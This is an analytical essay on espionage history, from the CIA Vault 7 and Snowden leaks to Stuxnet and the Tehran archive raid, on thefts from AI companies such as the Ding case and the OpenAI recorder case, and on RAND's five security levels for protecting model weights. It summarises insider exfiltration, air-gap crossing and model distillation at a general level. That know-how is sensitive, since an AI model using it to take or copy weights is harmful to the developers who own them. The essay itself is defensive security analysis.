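The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history, and put its size at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is almost 190 times the lower one because DevLAN had no system for monitoring what users did, so the investigators had to guess. They also found that:

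- users shared administrator passwords
- the network had no effective controls on removable drives
- users could reach old data indefinitely
- the CIA had not compartmentalised most of its sensitive cyber weapons

DevLAN had nevertheless met every CIA requirement then in force. The agency secured its main office network well but largely left the teams that ran specialised systems to oversee their own security. Staff had prioritised building weapons over protecting them, much as General Groves had prioritised speed over security at Los Alamos.

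At Schulte's trial, his lawyers cited these failures in his defence. They argued that hundreds of employees or contractors might have had access to the same information, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*. The first jury could not agree on the main charges. Prosecutors argued that after managers removed some of Schulte's administrator privileges, he restored an older version of the system in which he still had them, copied the backups and deleted the records of his actions. A second jury convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for espionage and other crimes, including possessing images of child sexual abuse.

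The CIA task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not obtain one folder, which held the finished versions of all the tools. It thought so because the folder was better protected than the rest, WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools than the folder held, and several terabytes of data would have been harder to copy out. This is encouraging for anyone guarding AI model weights, which are about as large, although size alone cannot have been much of a barrier if Schulte took 34 terabytes of other material, as the task force thought possible.

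| Theft | Where the thief worked | Amount taken | Time before the owner noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Abroad | Google gave no figure | Unknown for Google; the wider campaign began about six months earlier |
| C-17 files | Abroad | 65 gigabytes, by the hackers' own account | About three years |
| Snowden | Underground NSA site | More than 1.5 million documents | Nearly eleven months |
| Schulte | Secure CIA office | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | About a year |

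Snowden and Schulte gave their material to people who published it, which is how their employers learned the extent of the loss. The task force admitted that if Schulte had worked for a foreign state that kept quiet, the CIA might still not know about the theft. It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's specialised systems.

### What the NSA changed

In June 2013, the month of Snowden's first disclosures, the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net, which eventually had 40 parts. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the leaks, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats." A Pentagon commission had recommended in 1985 that nobody handle Top Secret material alone, and some parts of the programme applied this idea to administrators. Two authorised people now had to approve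 high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. The NSA also watched its staff for unusual behaviour and had independent auditors look for rule breaches.

The agency adopted these rules faster than it carried them out. By June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 of the 40 parts were complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven parts that concerned administrators and other privileged users, and reported in August 2016 that the NSA had fully carried out two of them, designing a new system of administrator privileges and counting its administrators. The NSA had partly carried out two more, requiring two people to enter data centres together and administrators to prove their identity in two ways.

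The other three had not worked. The NSA had failed to reduce the number of people with special privileges or the number allowed to move data on removable drives, and it could not fully monitor what privileged users did. According to Motherboard, it did not have a reliable list of those allowed to use such drives. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three sites, including the NSA's new data centre in Utah. Even if two people had to enter the room together, either could then have reached a machine without a key. The auditors concluded that the changes "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders, as quoted in Government Executive (2017).

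The NSA's progress remained slow, even though it had expert staff, a large budget and Congress demanding action. In 2019, six years after Snowden's leaks, its inspector general still found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls, and removable media that staff had not properly scanned for viruses, as Defense One (2019) reported.

It is hard to tell whether the reforms reduced theft. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, had been taking secret material home since the 1990s and was still doing so three years into the reforms. When he was arrested in August 2016, investigators found some 50 terabytes of data. The case of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard computer technician who leaked classified documents in 2022 and 2023, is more hopeful. He typed out some documents and took others home on paper to photograph. He leaked hundreds, while Snowden took more than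 a million. Controls on removable drives may explain part of the difference, but the two men worked for different organisations and Teixeira may never have tried to copy in bulk.

### Natanz and the record of air gaps

The main centrifuge halls of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz were underground, beneath concrete and earth, and anti-aircraft guns stood around the site. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no connection to the internet. Despite these protections, malicious code called Stuxnet reached the computers. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has admitted responsibility.

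Somebody almost certainly carried the code into the plant, knowingly or not. The security company Symantec traced the early infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, and later researchers identified several of these as suppliers of industrial control equipment and services. A visiting engineer could have brought the code from one of them on an infected laptop or USB drive. Dutch and American journalists have reported that someone recruited by Dutch intelligence delivered an early version, but no government has confirmed this.

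Once inside, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed. Burying the plant did not stop code that came in with authorised staff or their equipment.

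Stuxnet was sabotage, so it is limited evidence about theft. It could do its damage without sending anything back, whereas a thief must get the secret out. The program was about half a megabyte, while a terabyte of model weights is some two million times as large. Code that travels on the drives of unsuspecting engineers could bring out a password or a drawing, but a leading AI model would be hard to move this way.

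Spies have used the same route to gather information. In 2008 an infected USB drive plugged into a US military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious code to classified military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, in 2010 called this the most significant breach of US military computers ever. He did not say whether any secrets had been taken. The Pentagon banned removable drives for more than a year.

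In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed 17 known sets of malicious tools for attacking air-gapped networks. All of them relied on USB drives, and nearly all were built for spying. ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using sound or radio emissions to cross the gap, although academic researchers have demonstrated many such methods and such an attack may leave no trace. But the known attacks depended on someone plugging in a drive, which an organisation can control.

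Air gaps failed against Snowden and Schulte because both had legitimate access to the isolated side. The public record contains no comparable bulk theft from a properly isolated network by an outsider working from abroad without help from someone or something that entered the site. An air gap seems to force spies back to older methods, which are slower, riskier and somewhat vulnerable to guards and searches.

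### Two intrusions at the nuclear weapons agency

The best evidence for network separation comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Foreign hackers have entered its ordinary networks at least twice.

The first intrusion came through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many organisations used to manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates that the company sent out from March 2020, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers then chose a much smaller number to spy on. In December 2020 the Department of Energy confirmed that the code had reached its networks, including the NNSA's. It said the code had affected only business networks, not the agency's essential national security functions.

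The second attack used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, on servers that customers ran themselves. Hackers began exploiting it against the Department of Energy on 18 July 2025, and the department confirmed that the NNSA was among the victims. Microsoft blamed groups based in China for the wider campaign. The department said the attack had affected very few systems, partly because most of the department's work had moved to Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw. Bloomberg reported that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised.

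There is no public evidence that the hackers in either case reached classified systems, which the department keeps on separate networks. This counts in favour of separation, because two states with very capable hackers got into the agency that holds America's bomb designs, and the intruders of 2020 had up to nine months to find a way from there into the classified networks.

The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from the department itself and because the CIA took a year to notice its own loss. Moving to the cloud, which is unrelated to isolation, also helped in 2025. Ordinary networks can be valuable targets because they may hold the names, travel plans and personal problems of people with access to classified networks. Isolation also protects only what the owner chooses to isolate. Much of the C-17 material was unclassified, and nobody had thought it worth isolating.

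### The warehouse in Tehran

Iran kept the records of its past nuclear weapons work off any network that a foreign service could reach, so Israel had to steal them physically. The records were in 32 safes in an ordinary-looking warehouse in an industrial district of Tehran. Iran had moved them there to hide them and, according to a *New York Times* account based on Israeli briefings in July 2018, had posted no round-the-clock guard to avoid attracting attention.

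Agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had watched the building and knew the morning guards arrived at about seven. On the night of 31 January 2018 they disabled the alarms, broke through two doors and cut into some of the safes with torches. They had allowed six hours and 29 minutes for the job, to leave by five. They took about half a ton of material, including some 50,000 pages and 163 compact discs. They seem to have known which safes mattered most, which suggests they had inside information as well as good surveillance.

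American and British officials who examined the documents considered them genuine, and nuclear experts who saw parts of them found those parts consistent with what international inspectors had already gathered. Iran called the documents fabrications, and the Israeli account comes from the side that wanted to advertise its success.

The raid is the clearest modern evidence that guards matter. The burglars planned their timetable around the hours when nobody was there, and even a few armed guards on a night shift would have ruined that plan. The Mossad might have found another, perhaps by bribing a guard or recruiting an archivist, but either would have taken longer and carried a greater risk of exposure. Iran had relied on keeping the archive's location secret and had no adequate protection in place once the Mossad discovered it.

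The burglary also helps explain why break-ins are rare among known thefts from well-guarded sites. A state that can copy files from abroad or recruit an administrator has little reason to send two dozen people with cutting torches. It may do so when the secret is on paper, cannot be reached over a network, and is kept in a building that is empty at night. An organisation that isolates its most valuable files from networks should therefore expect more attempts to break in.

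A burglary is also much harder to hide. The morning guards found broken doors and cut safes, so Iran knew within hours that it had lost the archive.

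## What has been taken from AI companies, and how, 2018–2026

The publicly known losses at AI companies happened through employees, over networks and through the products the companies sell, in ordinary offices or on computers connected to the internet. No burglary like the one in Tehran has come to light at an AI company, and no American court appears to have found that a foreign state was behind any of the losses.

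### Two earlier insider cases

Saudi Arabia recruited insiders at Twitter before AI models were an obvious target. In late 2014 and early 2015, its representatives wanted to identify the people behind certain accounts, some of which had criticised the royal family. According to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to look up users' email addresses, dates of birth and IP addresses, which can reveal a user's approximate location. Prosecutors said the two men received cash, a luxury watch and other benefits.

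Twitter's managers eventually confronted Alzabarah about the accounts he had looked at. He left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors proved in court that a foreign government had bought access inside a Silicon Valley company, which no one has yet proved in an AI case. Twitter was not an AI company, though, and the Saudis wanted information about critics rather than technology.

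In 2018 the FBI arrested Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project who was leaving to join a Chinese car company. According to the FBI's complaint, cameras filmed him entering the project's laboratories while he was on paternity leave and coming out with a large box. Nobody stopped him, but the footage helped Apple prove what had happened. He admitted taking circuit boards and a server, and he had also copied files to his wife's laptop. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors did not accuse him of working for the Chinese government.

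### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models, and his job gave him access to confidential information about their hardware and software. He began copying this information on 21 May 2022.

Prosecutors said in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that he pasted material from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Google's data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential files leaving a network, did not catch them. The new PDFs probably lacked whatever marks the software used to recognise the originals, and an upload from a Google office to a Google service may not have looked strange.

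The uploads went on for almost a year. The first indictment covered more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). At trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages describing Google's specialised AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

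Ding took documents on how to build and run the machines that produce models. The trade secrets in the case did not include a model's weights. The documents are much smaller than weights, which RAND hoped would be protected partly by their size.

Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022, meeting investors for a start-up. When he was there again in December 2023, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building, so the records showed him at work in the United States. A guard who compared faces with photographs would probably have exposed his absence, but Ding had made most of his copies months earlier and had needed only a laptop.

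According to the indictment, Google first noticed a problem that same month through network monitoring, when Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Google did not search his older network activity until it learned, at the end of December, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then found the year of uploads, some 19 months after the first one. Security staff also checked camera footage and saw the colleague using Ding's badge, which corrected the misleading entry record.

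### Was it espionage for China?

Ding's links with Chinese companies are well documented. In June 2022, a few weeks after his first upload, a start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and one of its documents said the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

His links with the Chinese government are much less clear. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of many schemes that encourage skilled people to bring their expertise to China. He wrote in the application that he would help the country reach international standards in computing infrastructure. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the evidence also showed that he intended to benefit two entities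 controlled by the Chinese government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The espionage convictions did not last. American prosecutors must show that an economic spy intended to benefit a foreign government, or knew that the theft would do so. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled earlier in the case that they do not have to show that the government sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. But intent at the time of the theft matters, and Ding applied to the talent plan in late 2023, months after the main uploads had ended. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding meant to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded files that spring, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

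In June 2026 Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or grant him a new trial. He later threw out all seven espionage convictions but left the seven theft convictions in place, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500.

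This is therefore not a proven theft by a state. But the motive matters little when judging Google's defences, because a Chinese intelligence officer with Ding's job could have used the same note-taking program to get the same files.

### The recorder behind the television

The case that has done most to make AI companies worry about spies began at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in September 2026. The details are allegations that no court has tried.

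On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments. Cameras elsewhere in the building had repeatedly filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room. He had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there.

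The room had no camera when the device was placed there, so OpenAI installed one. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alfozan left a bag in a printer room the same day. Security staff searched the bag and found his wallet, identification and a second recording device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, or trying to, which carries up to five years in prison.

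Computer records supplied more of the evidence. About six weeks before the device appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. In late September someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building an audio recorder, encrypting its memory card and making two more. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

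It is unknown whether OpenAI lost anything. The company copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any file on it, so there is no proof that the device recorded a conversation. OpenAI also said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

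Prosecutors have suggested a link with the Saudi state but have not charged one. When they announced the arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats. Prosecutors then told the court that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. They wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both, as quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also alleged that a Saudi military official had paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's family to leave on 12 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail, whatever the amount.

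These facts justify suspicion, but they may have innocent explanations. A country investing heavily in AI would naturally try to hire a Saudi engineer from OpenAI, and a consulate may help a citizen who is in jail. On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier held Alfozan as a flight risk, released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

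Alfozan's lawyer had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that this assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to return him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December.

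If the prosecutors' account is right, physical security worked better in this case than in most of the earlier ones. Camera footage led to a suspect, a new camera filmed him returning, and a bag search turned up a second device. The first device was in place for about two days, while the bugs in the American embassy's typewriters in Moscow went unnoticed for eight years. It also matters whether OpenAI found the first device through a routine inspection or by chance, because a company can repeat an inspection.

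But none of this kept the suspect out. His job gave him access to the building, and the rule that only executives and their assistants could reserve the room would not by itself have stopped anyone from walking in. Guards at the door of a SCIF or similar room would have had a chance to find the recorder. OpenAI could have had such a room without fortifying the whole building.

### Spy-catchers at the labs

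The big AI companies have begun to hire people who used to catch or run spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from November 2026 that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. The newspaper relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, but some appointments are public. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas as its head of corporate security after he had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

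The companies have also divided up their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and keeps its private meeting rooms apart from those open to visitors. At Meta, the group working on the company's most advanced AI has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This compartmentalisation reduces the number of employees who could plant a recorder or read a whiteboard, but it does not stop people with authorised access from doing so.

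The new investigators may help with those people. General Groves also placed undercover agents among his workers, and the agents had more success at Berkeley and Chicago than at Los Alamos. This approach can cast suspicion on the wrong person, as it did when investigators fixed on Wen Ho Lee. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and a company that treated nationality as evidence could drive away innocent staff while missing an American who stole for money.

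Some spies may never enter a company's offices. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure staff after they joined. American prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who used stolen or invented identities to get remote work at US companies. An impostor who works from home can receive a company laptop and a password without meeting a guard, so the checks that matter are those made during hiring.

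### Intrusions over networks

In OpenAI's best-known intrusion, a hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed their work in early 2023 and took details about the design of the company's AI technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government. The *New York Times* reported the intrusion in July 2024, citing people familiar with the incident.

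That belief may have been correct, but if one person could read those discussions, a foreign intelligence service probably could have too. The theft also involved algorithmic insights, which staff have to share to work together. Los Alamos had the same problem with its weekly colloquium, though a spy had to attend in person.

The clearest case of a state entering an AI developer's network is the breach of Microsoft, which also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. In November 2023 hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the agency behind the SolarWinds operation, guessed the password of an old test account. They read the emails of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the breach in January 2024. In March it disclosed that the hackers had since used stolen information to reach some of its source code. According to Microsoft, they were at first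 looking for what the company knew about them. There is no public evidence that they were after AI models.

Companies that provide services to AI developers have also had intrusions. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, said in May 2024 that someone might have obtained passwords and access keys belonging to users of one of its services. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken names, email addresses and other details of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed website traffic. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems, but the stolen details could help someone write convincing fake messages to those customers.

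### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time). The International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts and backed by about 30 countries, found no such case as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since.

Model weights have also leaked after developers shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. At least in Mistral's case, the person responsible was authorised to use the files. Fortifying the developers' own data centres would not have protected the copies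 held by outsiders.

As with earlier espionage, the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that the defences work. A company may notice an intrusion and not announce it, as OpenAI did in 2023. A thief could run a stolen model privately, or train it further until outsiders no longer recognised it. States may also have had little reason to steal models, because they can download some capable ones for free and imitate the others more cheaply than they could steal them.

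### Distillation by Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

A company that wants to distil a rival's model first needs accounts that give it access. It then sends the model a very large number of questions or tasks, chosen to cover the abilities it wants, such as programming or step-by-step reasoning. It saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model learns only what the answers reveal, and the company still needs its own chips and a reasonably good model to start with.

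In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and said the companies had got it through resellers. The figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot see the account records behind them.

Distillation is not in itself illegal, and AI developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competing products, so customers who do so may be breaching their contract. Distillers collect answers that the developer chose to provide, whereas Ding took confidential documents. Opening accounts under false names makes the conduct look worse and might break other laws, but does not turn the answers into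 trade secrets. In talks with American officials in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

People also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Both accounts may be self-interested, since officials who want tighter controls have a reason to stress copying and people close to the Chinese companies have a reason to play it down. The second view fits how the technique works better, because distillation cannot supply the chips, the starting model or the engineers who make training run efficiently. It may still save a company that is behind much of the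 time and money needed to find out which training examples work.

Physical fortification does not prevent distillation, because customers have to receive the model's answers. A data centre inside a mountain would send a distiller the same answers as one in a business park. An air gap would stop distillation, but it would also cut off customers. Developers can check who their customers are, limit how much each may ask, look for suspicious patterns across accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. They can also keep their strongest models for internal use, which would prevent outsiders from questioning them, though insiders and hackers could still try to steal them.

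### A small and self-selected record

| Case | Route | What the thief took or sought | What exposed it | Evidence of a state's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2014–15 | Insiders | Personal data of users | Company's questions about account access | Conviction for acting as a Saudi agent |
| Apple, 2018 | Insider | Files, circuit boards and a server | Resignation, then computer records and cameras | None alleged |
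| Google (Ding), 2022–23 | Insider | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | Network monitoring and news of his start-up | Judge found it insufficient |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Network | Discussions of AI designs | Unknown; public through the press | None known |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Network | Emails and some source code | Company's security team | Microsoft blamed Russian intelligence |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Insider with a hidden device | Executives' conversations, allegedly | Staff found it; cameras led to a suspect | Suggested but not charged |
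| Distillation, to 2026 | Public product | Models' answers | Patterns in customers' use | US agencies accused companies |

These cases show that every route except a break-in has worked at a technology company, or has at least led to a serious accusation, but they don't show which route is most common. Three of the four insider cases came to light because the companies called in federal investigators, who need a suspect they can name and preferably arrest, and they rarely get one when a hacker is abroad. Companies can decide for themselves whether to disclose many kinds of intrusion, and they have customers and investors to consider. Nearly all the evidence is also American. Chinese AI companies may have lost just as much to foreign intelligence services, but they would have little reason to announce it.

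These cases don't test fortification either, because none of the offices was defended anything like Los Alamos. Stricter building security might have kept out the recorder and would probably have stopped Zhang's box. It would have made no difference to the Microsoft intrusion or to distillation, and little to Ding, who sent files out over the internet. Stopping him would have required tighter control of what employees could send from their laptops, or a separate network for the most sensitive designs.

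The lack of known break-ins at AI companies is slightly more informative than it was at Los Alamos, because ordinary offices are much easier to enter. If foreign services have not broken into them, guards are unlikely to be the reason. This applies less to the data centres that hold the weights, which have their own fences and guards.

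## What plans to protect AI models ask of buildings, 2024–2026

No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading AI model's weights, so anyone planning to protect them has few past cases to learn from. RAND therefore interviewed 32 experts in 2024, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. Its researchers listed the ways a thief might get the weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and described what a company would need to stop those attackers at five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Only the top two levels are meant to stop states, and buildings and guards are a small part of both.

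### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skills and resources, and matched a security level to each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Physical security it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre, which has guards |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Entry for authorised people only; a visitor log; secure offices |
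| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | More guards; a log of all access; no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Many more guards; supervision of everyone inside; rigorous inspection of devices |

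Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Even SL1 includes guards, and a company that rents servers from a standard cloud provider meets SL2's rule about guarded data centres without building anything. Most of the physical measures added at the higher levels limit what people may do and carry inside.

The researchers asked experts to score each method of theft from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score represented the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that has worried only about criminals may have no defence against those methods.

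The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, and about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and RAND cautiously defines SL5, the highest level, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

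### Counting the ways in

Grouping RAND's nine categories by route gives a rough idea of how many of the 38 methods a building could affect.

| Route to the weights | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Software, passwords and networks | 20 | Exploiting a software flaw; guessing a password; finding a forgotten copy; distillation |
| People | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |
| Suppliers | 3 | Tampering with equipment or code that the company buys |
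| Listening in or crossing an air gap | 3 | Hidden microphones; stray emissions; an infected USB drive |
| Physical access to equipment | 7 | Posing as a cleaner; stealing a laptop; an armed break-in |

The first three rows contain 28 methods, almost three-quarters of the list. The grouping is imprecise, because tricking an employee into revealing a password counts as a password method even though it targets a person. Guards at a data centre cannot stop a few of the seven physical methods, such as copying an employee's laptop in a hotel room or at an airport. But the three methods in the fourth row often require someone to get close to the equipment or bring something to it, so good physical security might help against as many as ten methods.

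Some of these attacks are easier than they sound. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, thieves posing as overnight cleaners fitted devices that recorded what staff typed. Using equipment that cost about $3,000, researchers have extracted secret keys from a computer in another room by measuring its electrical emissions. A foreign intelligence service can also anonymously hire local criminals to break into a poorly guarded office, at almost no risk to its own officers. RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 American data breaches, almost 12 per cent of which had a physical element. Few of those breaches can have been state operations, but they are evidence that companies still lose data to people who turn up in person.

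Strong protection against one route of theft does not make up for weak protection against another. A company could lose its model through an unlocked server room despite excellent software, or through a forgotten backup despite a strong perimeter. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB drive in the street. It held details of the airport's patrols and cameras, and the plans for protecting the Queen there. Heathrow is one of the most closely guarded sites in Britain, but its guards could not protect a copy lying in the street. RAND therefore wants companies to gather all copies of the weights in a small number of monitored systems before they try anything more ambitious.

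### What SL4 and SL5 add

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and guards | More guards and electronic surveillance; a log of all access; a ban on devices near the weights | Many more guards; supervised access for everyone; routine inspection of devices |
| Access to the weights | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a built-in delay for review | A completely isolated network; no spare means of recovering encryption keys |
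| Software | Only approved programs; a security team able to find unknown flaws | Programs written in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |
| Hardware | Audited devices; special hardware for all outside connections; protection against simple eavesdropping | Formal verification of key components; artificial noise and delays to disguise emissions |
| Staff | Tests of employees' integrity; an advanced programme to detect insiders; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

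SL4 also requires four independent layers of security, and SL5 requires eight, because a leading state may hold dozens of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). A company can survive the failure of one layer if the others do not depend on it. A strong perimeter would supply only one or two of these layers.

Almost all the experts supported confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected part of the chip. This makes it very hard for an administrator, or a thief who has opened the server, to read the weights even while the model is running. The technology was not ready for this use in mid-2024. If it comes to work well, it will provide some of the protection that a locked room does now, because reaching the machine will no longer be enough to read the weights.

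SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence material, which it keeps in SCIFs. RAND's Sella Nevo has pointed out that the whole company would not have to move into a SCIF. The supervision and inspections apply mainly to the place that holds the weights. Engineers elsewhere could use the model through an interface that returns its answers but not the weights, and the sales staff could stay where they are.

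A model on sale is harder to protect because it has to answer customers over the internet, so RAND exempts weights in production use from complete isolation. RAND proposed developing a device that would run the model without ever releasing its weights, modelled on the tamper-resistant modules that banks and others use to hold encryption keys. Until such a device exists, a fortified and isolated site can fully protect a model only before its release, because selling access means running another copy somewhere less isolated.

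Isolation also needs constant maintenance. Many classified networks run automatic tests to check that they have no link to the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communications turned up on such networks about 300 times a year. A technician's temporary cable could connect a data centre to the outside world even if its fences were perfect.

### Two thousand people or fifty

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the cost. A calculation with an invented level of risk illustrates why the number might matter.

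Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* people is a spy is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one spy is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 86 per cent for 2,000 people and about 5 per cent for 50. Guards at the entrance do not change either figure, because everyone in the calculation has a pass.

The main weakness of this illustration is its assumption that spies are spread at random. David Greenglass's brother-in-law recruited him, and a foreign service that learned only 50 people had access would concentrate on them. It would have to make each of them about forty times as likely to spy to bring the overall risk back to 86 per cent. That is a lot, but a state willing to threaten people's families could raise the odds considerably. A small group may also be worse at noticing a thief, as the eight or so people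 cleared for Christopher Boyce's vault were.

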